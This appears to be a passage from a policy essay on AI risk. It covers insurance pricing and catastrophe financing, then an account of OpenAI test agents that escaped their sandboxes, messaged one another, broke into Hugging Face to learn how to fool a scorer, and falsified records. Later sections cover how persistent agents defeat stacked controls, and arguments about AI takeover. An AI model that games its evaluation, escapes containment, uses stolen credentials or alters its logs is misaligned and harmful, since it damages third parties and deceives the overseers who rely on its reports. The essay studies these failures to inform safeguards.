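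Suppose a bank's AI agent handles two million requests a year, one request in a million leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $50,000. The expected loss is $100,000. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, by 1.5 because banking is risky, and by 1.25 for accumulation, which gives $150,000. With a profit margin of 10%, the premium is about $167,000. The premium would double if the bank used the agent twice as much.

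Tests cannot easily establish the probability in this example. To be 99% confident that no more than one request in a million leads to a claim, testers would need to run about 4.6 million requests without a single claim, and someone would have to check the results. The accumulation figure is even harder to estimate. If it should be 5 instead of 1.25, the premium is a quarter of what it should be. GovAI agrees that the accumulation figure is the least certain part of the formula.

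Some recent trends push the price of insuring AI down, and others push it up. AIUC estimates that reported incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use of AI grew about four and a half times a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80%, although the total quadrupled. GovAI warns that the incident figures are too noisy to support strong conclusions. The largest claims appear to be growing. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy for one passenger. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, saying that false statements in an AI search result had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

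### Would insurers make AI safer?

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argued on the website Lawfare that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that encourages firms to reduce the risks. Trout answered them in an article that the Institute for Law & AI also published. He says he finished the research before he joined AIUC, which did not fund it.

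Trout accepts that insurance can make customers careless, but argues that AI developers already take too little care, so insurers have room to improve matters. A developer pays for all of its safety research, while its competitors share the benefits. An insurer that covers several developers gains from research that makes all of them safer. A developer also cannot lose more than it owns, and premiums would help to correct for that.

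Trout thinks even crude premiums would help. An insurer that cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one can still charge more when a developer deploys its model more widely. This would discourage reckless expansion, but it would not reward safety. If two developers of the same size each pay a $50 million premium, the one that spends an extra $10 million on safeguards gets no discount for it.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from cyber insurance, where insurers sometimes tried to suppress evidence of negligence instead of preventing the next attack. Trout proposes making developers disclose their safeguards and pay for certain catastrophes whether or not they were negligent, so that they would gain little by hiding evidence of negligence. He cites American laws from the 1910s that made employers pay for workplace injuries. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though machinery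 and working conditions also changed over that period.

GovAI offers newer evidence in defence of cyber insurers. Among the largest US insurers in this market, the best quarter pay out a much smaller share of their premiums than average, and the gap between best and worst widened when ransomware attacks surged in 2020. In a German survey, losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers may have achieved both results by making their customers safer, but they could also have done so by choosing safer customers. They can also lower the share they pay out by charging more.

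Insurers seem most likely to help ordinary companies that use AI. There are thousands of these companies, and many could take cheap precautions that clearly work. For example, an insurer could have required PocketOS to keep a separate backup before selling it a policy.

The sceptics have a stronger case for the developers of the most capable models. There are only a handful of them, and they know far more about their models than any insurer does. Trout himself says that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy as much cover as they need. Insurers will have little influence over these developers if they are unwilling to insure them.

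### Who would pay for a catastrophe?

According to GovAI, private insurers could pay for a disaster costing the low tens of billions of dollars but would offer almost no coverage above $50 billion. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout assumes they could cover most of a $20 billion loss. Larger losses need another source of money, and each proposal for providing it gives developers a different reason to be careful.

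| Proposal | Who pays | What still makes developers careful | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual insurer | All member developers | Premiums, inspections and pressure from other members | Losses above the fund |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Higher interest for riskier developers | Losses above the bond or outside its terms |
| Strict liability shared by the industry | The responsible developer, then the others | Fear of losing their own assets | Losses above what the industry owns |
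| Higher punitive damages | A developer that causes a smaller accident | The cost of accidents that could have been much worse | The catastrophe itself |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, perhaps with later repayment | Only the part of the loss that developers and insurers keep | Losses above any limit in the law |

### A mutual insurer

Trout proposes that AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and pay premiums based on how much they deploy and how dangerous their systems are. The mutual would inspect its members, and no single member would control its board. Without a mutual, he expects the largest companies to set up private insurers of their own, as Google and Microsoft already have. Those insurers would not be independent enough to restrain their owners, and smaller developers might have no cover.

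Trout's model is nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American reactor owners founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, gave it financial backing. Nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% based on safety reports. Critical safety incidents have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. Regulators also tightened their rules after the accident, so the insurers' share of the improvement is uncertain.

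The nuclear mutual's success does not show that a mutual could pay the victims of an AI disaster, because it covers its members' own losses, such as a wrecked reactor, while the Price-Anderson scheme compensates the public. The comparison is also weak because AI developers compete for the same customers and would have to show inspectors their most valuable secrets. Electricity companies tended to serve separate regions, so they could discuss safety problems without losing customers.

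An AI mutual would also have very few members. If five developers each paid $400 million a year, the fund would take ten years to reach $20 billion, and it would hold only $6 billion if a disaster happened after three years. The mutual could make members pay more after a disaster, as reactor owners must, but if the disaster scared investors away from AI, members might be short of money when those payments were due.

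If developers refuse to form a mutual, Trout suggests governments could make them buy catastrophe insurance and make ordinary insurers provide it jointly. Premiums would probably be higher, but safer developers could not leave the scheme to avoid paying for riskier ones.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors before a disaster. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a fund for three years, and an insurer pays them extra interest for the risk. If a disaster meets the conditions in the contract, the insurer keeps as much of the money as the contract allows. Otherwise, investors get it back at the end. The money is certain to be there, but holding the full amount in advance makes this cover expensive. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, according to GovAI.

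Some of their supporters hope that the interest rate would show how dangerous investors think a developer is. But investors can judge the danger only if they know what the developer knows, and somebody would still have to inspect its systems for them.

Writing the conditions for a bond's payout is also difficult. Leung and colleagues point out that AI disasters have no agreed measurement comparable to a hurricane's wind speed. A bond that paid out whenever a model was unavailable for more than a week would have paid when Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026, although few services can have depended on it by then. It would pay nothing if a model gave thousands of hospitals wrong answers for a month. A condition based on total insurance claims would fit the losses better, but investors might wait years to learn whether they would get their money back.

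### Liability rules

Liability insurance is worth buying only if somebody can successfully sue. Under strict liability, a developer has to pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Lawmakers could also make the developer the only company that victims may sue, as nuclear law does with reactor operators. This would avoid a long argument about whose fault the harm was, but it would also give companies that use the model less reason to be careful.

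The developer responsible for an accident may not have enough money to cover the damage. One proposal that GovAI describes would divide the remaining cost among the other developers, which would give them a strong reason to report a reckless competitor. But careful companies would also have to pay for an accident they could not prevent, and some might go bankrupt too.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of GovAI's co-authors, wants courts to make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. He would increase punitive damages, which are paid on top of a victim's compensation, when a developer causes a smaller accident that could have become a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure. The extra payment would reflect the risk the developer imposed on everyone else.

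Suppose $U$ is the average harm per year that the developer could never pay for, and $q$ is the yearly chance of a smaller accident of the same kind. To make the developer pay $U$ a year on average, the extra damages for each accident would have to be

$$D = \frac{U}{q}$$

If a system has a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, $U$ is $100 million. If the chance of a smaller accident is 5%, the court should add $2 billion to the damages for each smaller accident. But if the chance of the catastrophe is really one in 10,000, the right figure is $20 billion. A court would have to choose between these figures with very little evidence, and many developers could not pay the larger one.

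Weil's proposed punitive damages would make developers more careful only about catastrophes that give some warning through smaller accidents. They would also make developers harder to insure. California and New York do not let companies insure against punitive damages, and other scholars want to limit such damages so that insurers can predict their losses. Limits would make it easier to compensate victims, while Weil's rule would do more to discourage developers from taking risks. Requiring insurance for ordinary damages, and making developers pay punitive damages themselves, could partly achieve both aims.

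### A government backstop

Only a government could pay for the largest losses. A government backstop for AI, like the American one for terrorism, would let private insurers sell more cover because they would know the most they could lose. Leung and colleagues think it would also create the greatest moral hazard of the structures they compared. They expect it to be adopted last, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act.

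GovAI replies that taxpayers already bear this risk. A government would almost certainly help after a disaster large enough to threaten the economy, and developers currently pay nothing for that protection. This is a good argument for a backstop that charges for its protection in advance, which the terrorism programme does not do.

Suppose the government promised to pay up to $200 billion of losses above the first $50 billion. If it had a one in a thousand chance each year of paying the full amount, a fair charge for the whole industry would be $200 million a year. If the chance were one in a hundred, the charge would be $2 billion. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, but either charge would be better than none. The government could lower the charge for developers that passed independent inspections.

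Better estimates could come from an existing exercise. Each year the US Treasury's insurance office asks terrorism insurers to work out what they would lose in an imagined attack. GovAI suggests including an attack that uses AI. This would cost little, and insurers might discover how much silent cover they have sold.

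## Do these safeguards hold against an AI that works around them, or a loss that cannot be repaired?

Safeguards against routine failures assume that the failing system does not work against them. A hospital's main server may break down, but it does not find and disable its backup. An AI agent could do that if the backup stood in the way of its task. Perez considers agentic AI new because a sufficiently capable system can act strategically against an attempt to stop it. Other assumptions could also fail. An agent could find one flaw that lets it bypass two controls that were expected to fail separately, or it could alter the logs so that a failure may go unnoticed.

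Another objection is that some losses cannot be repaired or compensated. Hospitals already face this on a small scale, as when the London outage left a donor organ unused. But the patient and the hospital survived, and the hospital could investigate. If a disaster killed everyone, or left people permanently unable to overrule an AI system, nobody could restore the service, collect the insurance or learn from the mistake. Fallback, recovery and insurance all act after a failure, so the only protection against such a disaster is to make it less likely. Even a small risk adds up over time, and a one in a thousand chance each year comes to nearly one in ten over a century.

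An AI can evade its safeguards without causing irreparable loss, and the reverse is also possible. For instance, a faulty AI warning system could set off a nuclear war without evading anything. A break-in in July 2026 is the best evidence so far on evasion, but it is much weaker evidence on irreparable loss.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, computer environments it had tried to seal off from the internet. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly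 available.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents that could not properly solve their task looked for other ways to get a passing score.

Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages in software they shared and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

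The agents got out through a flaw that OpenAI did not know about, then used login details that some of Hugging Face's users had exposed on the internet. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
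| 27 June | An alarm leads OpenAI staff to similar activity, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the shared software, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents begin to reach the internet through another flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
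| 19 July | An alarm alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |

Hugging Face therefore learned the source four days after its announcement and nine days after the break-in began. The two companies made the connection when OpenAI found stolen login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those logins during its own response.

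Hugging Face detected the intrusion with monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They also needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the safety filters on the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A company without such a fallback would have had no AI to do this analysis during the emergency.

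The damage was limited. The agents obtained administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private collections of code. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently related to the tests. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models.

### What the attack shows about outside defences

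A company could detect and contain such an attack without knowing where it came from, and repair the damage by ordinary means, which is encouraging. But the defenders may deserve only part of the credit, because Wijk and colleagues found that the attack had weakened considerably by the morning of 12 July. Many of the agents had reached the end of their runs by then, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, and the break-in had produced little that would help fool the scorer.

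The agents also were not trying to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. Agents trying to destroy data or stay hidden for months would have been a much harder test of the defences.

The attack is more worrying as a test of OpenAI's internal safeguards. OpenAI closed one route on 5 and 6 July, but its agents were using another by 8 July. Repairing a generator does not prompt this kind of workaround. Even after the attack, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the shared software.

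OpenAI concludes that developers need several independent controls, so that agents have to get past all of them. This is redundancy again, but the usual arithmetic only works if nothing is searching for a way through. Suppose there are three controls, and each blocks 99% of attempts. An agent that had to pass all three in a single attempt would succeed about once in a million tries. But if it can keep its place after passing each control, it needs an average of only 100 attempts at each, or 300 altogether. Hundreds of agents that share their discoveries could make 300 attempts very quickly.

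The controls protect much better if failed attempts raise an alarm and someone then stops the agent. The agent gets past all three controls about one time in eight if 1% of failed attempts lead to it being stopped, and about one time in 1,300 if 10% do. An alarm achieves nothing if the staff let the test continue, as they did on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

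OpenAI's commercial products have safeguards that the test lacked. In preliminary experiments, adding the usual software and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. OpenAI also had a second model review records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This result may be too favourable, because the agents had not been trying to get past that reviewer. They did expect the scorer to read their records, and many looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries, although all the false entries they found were small trials.

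The investigation also had a common-cause problem. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the analysis. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out. They also did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the missed alarms comes from the company.

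### The case for relying on resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. They use "normal" in its everyday sense, unlike Perrow. They think an AI system's power depends mostly on what people let it control, and that people can limit its access, monitor it and build in fail-safes. A company will not usually give a system an important job until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so most failures should appear while they are still small.

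Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, over attempts to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. They argue that such restrictions would create single points of failure. They do not claim that a catastrophe is impossible, but they think nobody can estimate its probability well enough to justify drastic restrictions. They think governments should instead choose policies that help in many possible futures.

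The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues that society needs protection outside the model because safeguards inside it are weak. Developers can leave them out, users can sometimes remove them, and the same skill often serves both attackers and defenders. For example, governments can enforce fraud laws against AI-written phishing emails, companies can improve spam filters, and insurers or compensation schemes can repay victims.

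The essay's main precedent is cars. Seat belts, speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving helped reduce road deaths, which began to fall in about 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. This comparison supports relying on resilience when harm is frequent and limited. But car makers and governments had decades to learn, and each crash killed only a few people.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, adds an economic reason. Jackson expects frequent "normal AI accidents", in Perrow's sense, because firms are adding unpredictable agents to systems that were already complex and tightly coupled. A country's success with AI will then depend on how much of the benefit remains after the accidents.

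Suppose two countries each gain $500 billion a year from advanced AI, but one starts two years earlier. The early country loses 40% of its gains to accidents, and the later one, which is better prepared, loses 20%. The early country is $600 billion ahead when the later one starts. After accident losses, the later country gains $100 billion a year more than the early one, so it catches up in six years.

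This example works because both countries survive their accidents. Jackson is arguing about futures between extreme abundance and human extinction, where the harms of AI are large but bearable. Perrow's theory supports resilience only in such futures, because his answer to catastrophic accidents was to abandon the technology.

### The case that there is no second attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider a future that Jackson leaves aside. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. Their argument has roughly four steps.

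1. Developers do not write a modern AI's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, which can produce a system with goals that nobody chose.
2. For almost any goal, it helps to have more resources and to avoid being switched off.
3. An AI much more capable than people could take those resources and defeat any attempt to stop it. Humanity would die because it was in the way, even if the AI had no hatred of people.
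4. Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to do this, but the methods must work the first time on one that is strong enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this last problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but they cannot reach it in space to replace a faulty part. With an AI that could kill everyone, engineers would not get to build a better one after a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to agree to halt development of such systems worldwide.

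If an AI could and would kill everyone, there would be no recovery. People disagree about whether anyone will build such a system, whether it would have such goals, and how much could be learned from weaker systems first. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that AIs can develop goals their developers did not intend, although pursuing a better score is very different from trying to take over the world. OpenAI had not intended its agents to cheat, and it later found that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating.

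If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, spare models, paper forms and a fund to compensate victims would be useless against an AI much more intelligent than people. Controls that prevent escape would still matter, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect people to design any that such a system could not get around.

### Speed, capability and warnings

Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be time to adapt because hospitals, banks and governments adopt technology slowly. That is a good reason to expect those institutions to change slowly, but a weaker reason to expect slow accidents. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was still inside its developer's laboratory, and no hospital or bank had adopted it. Once its agents could run commands in one part of Hugging Face's systems, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level control of several parts. The attack took place mostly over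 a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alarms to reach someone within minutes on any day.

The two sides also disagree about what a more capable AI could do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is not the same as power, because a clever system can do little without access to money, machines or people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that a sufficiently intelligent system would find its own access. The agents did this when they used exposed login details and unknown flaws to enter systems without permission. But they gained access only to one company's computers, they never managed to erase their earlier cheating from the records, and Hugging Face could remove them. The incident shows that limits on access are weaker than they look, but it does not show that an AI could overcome every defence.

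The most important disagreement is about whether repairable accidents will give enough warning before an irreparable one. Suppose each serious AI accident has a 1% chance of being irreparable, independently of the others. There is then a 90% chance of at least ten repairable accidents to learn from before the first irreparable one. If the chance is 50%, half the time there are none. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits the first case better. Yudkowsky and Soares think the chance rises sharply once AI becomes capable enough, so a long record of repairable accidents with weaker systems would offer little reassurance about stronger ones. A system that planned to take control would also have a reason to behave well until it could succeed.

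The Hugging Face attack supports part of each view. Smaller failures came first, from May onwards, and resembled the attack closely enough to be useful warnings, but OpenAI still did not prevent it. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal judgement, and we cannot tell from the incident how many more warnings there will be.

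A warning also helps only if people find out what caused it. METR wants independent investigators to ask whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other conditions, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover those questions. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Aviation's near-miss reports are a useful example of how to share warnings, but an AI developer may have trained a new model before investigators finish studying the old one.

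### When every control works as designed

A control can fail to stop an AI even if nothing in it is broken. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for such failures at an imaginary AI company whose agents write and change the company's code. They based the company on public documents from real developers. They count control as lost when staff can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

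They began by reading published safety policies as they would a machine's design, asking who makes each decision and how that person learns whether it worked. They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The policies assigned nobody to some important tasks, including pausing an AI system and reporting incidents. The policies also named someone who could expand an AI's use, but no one who could reduce it. Companies may have assigned these jobs privately, but outsiders cannot check.

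Their next method, which grew out of Leveson's work on accidents in which no part broke, examines each command in the system for ways it could cause harm. A command to shut down an agent can be correct and still arrive too late because the warning waited in a queue or staff needed approval. The public documents describe monitoring with a delay of about 30 minutes. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds, about 1/200 of that delay, so such a monitor would have raised the alarm only after the database was gone.

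A third method is to look for ways that ordinary work can gradually weaken the controls. In the imaginary company, one set of policies determines what the agents may do, what the monitors look for and how carefully people review the code. Staff under pressure to work faster may loosen all three at once. Each change seems reasonable, but the controls end up missing the same problems. This is another common-cause failure, with the policies as the shared cause. A model upgrade can also weaken the controls suddenly, because staff adjusted them to the old model.

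The explanation an agent submits with its code can sway human reviewers too. As agents write more of the company's code and tests, their habits become the standard for judging new work. An error that agents make consistently could then start to look normal.

A developer could act on these findings now by naming someone with the power to pause a system, measuring the time from alarm to intervention, and retesting every control after a model upgrade. But Carlucci and colleagues did not observe a real company, so they cannot say how often the problems occur. The method for finding gradual weakening also relies on the assumption that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. It does not cover an agent that deliberately searches for the weakest control, as OpenAI's agents did.

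### What a government would need ready

If a company loses control of an AI system, a government may have to respond within hours. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments should not prepare only for the crises they think most likely. Influenza was the leading pandemic threat on Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the plans did not allow for a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. British risk assessments also exclude emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a one in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. An irreparable AI disaster could be excluded simply because officials cannot estimate its probability.

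Mengesha and colleagues would start from what a government must be able to do. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud company shut it down. They can discover that nobody has this power without knowing how likely the scenario is.

The method has three steps. Planners first write eight varied scenarios for each of four kinds of crisis: loss of control, seizure of power with AI, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They then judge whether each government capability would apply in each scenario, whether officials could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, and how much good and harm it would do. Finally, they choose which capabilities to build first. A government might favour those that help in many scenarios, or those it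 would need in the worst ones.

In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities and judged that governments could not use most of the 13 in time without preparing beforehand. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most ways of choosing. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome without doing too much harm, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of the scenarios, while containing an AI already in use qualified in 32%. A government that practised only its meetings and telephone calls might therefore be well organised but unable to stop the AI.

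Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. This is the opposite of redundancy, because one gap is enough for the whole response to fail. If each capability has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 will work only about 28% of the time:

$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$$

Perfecting one of the 12 would raise this to just 31%, while raising all of them to 99% would bring it to about 89%. A government that spends its whole budget on a better shutdown order may therefore gain little if it still cannot detect the system or reach the companies running it.

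The exact figures deserve little weight because the researchers made the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings for any one judgement. A different team might find substitutes for capabilities that these researchers considered essential. But the exercise identifies work that a government could begin without deciding whether Narayanan and Kapoor or Yudkowsky and Soares are right. It could appoint a responsible agency, agree on emergency contacts with cloud companies and test whether they can cut off a system at night. These preparations might contain an escaped AI while people can still stop it. They would not help against one that had already become too powerful to stop, so a government that takes that possibility seriously also needs a way to prevent anyone from building such an AI.
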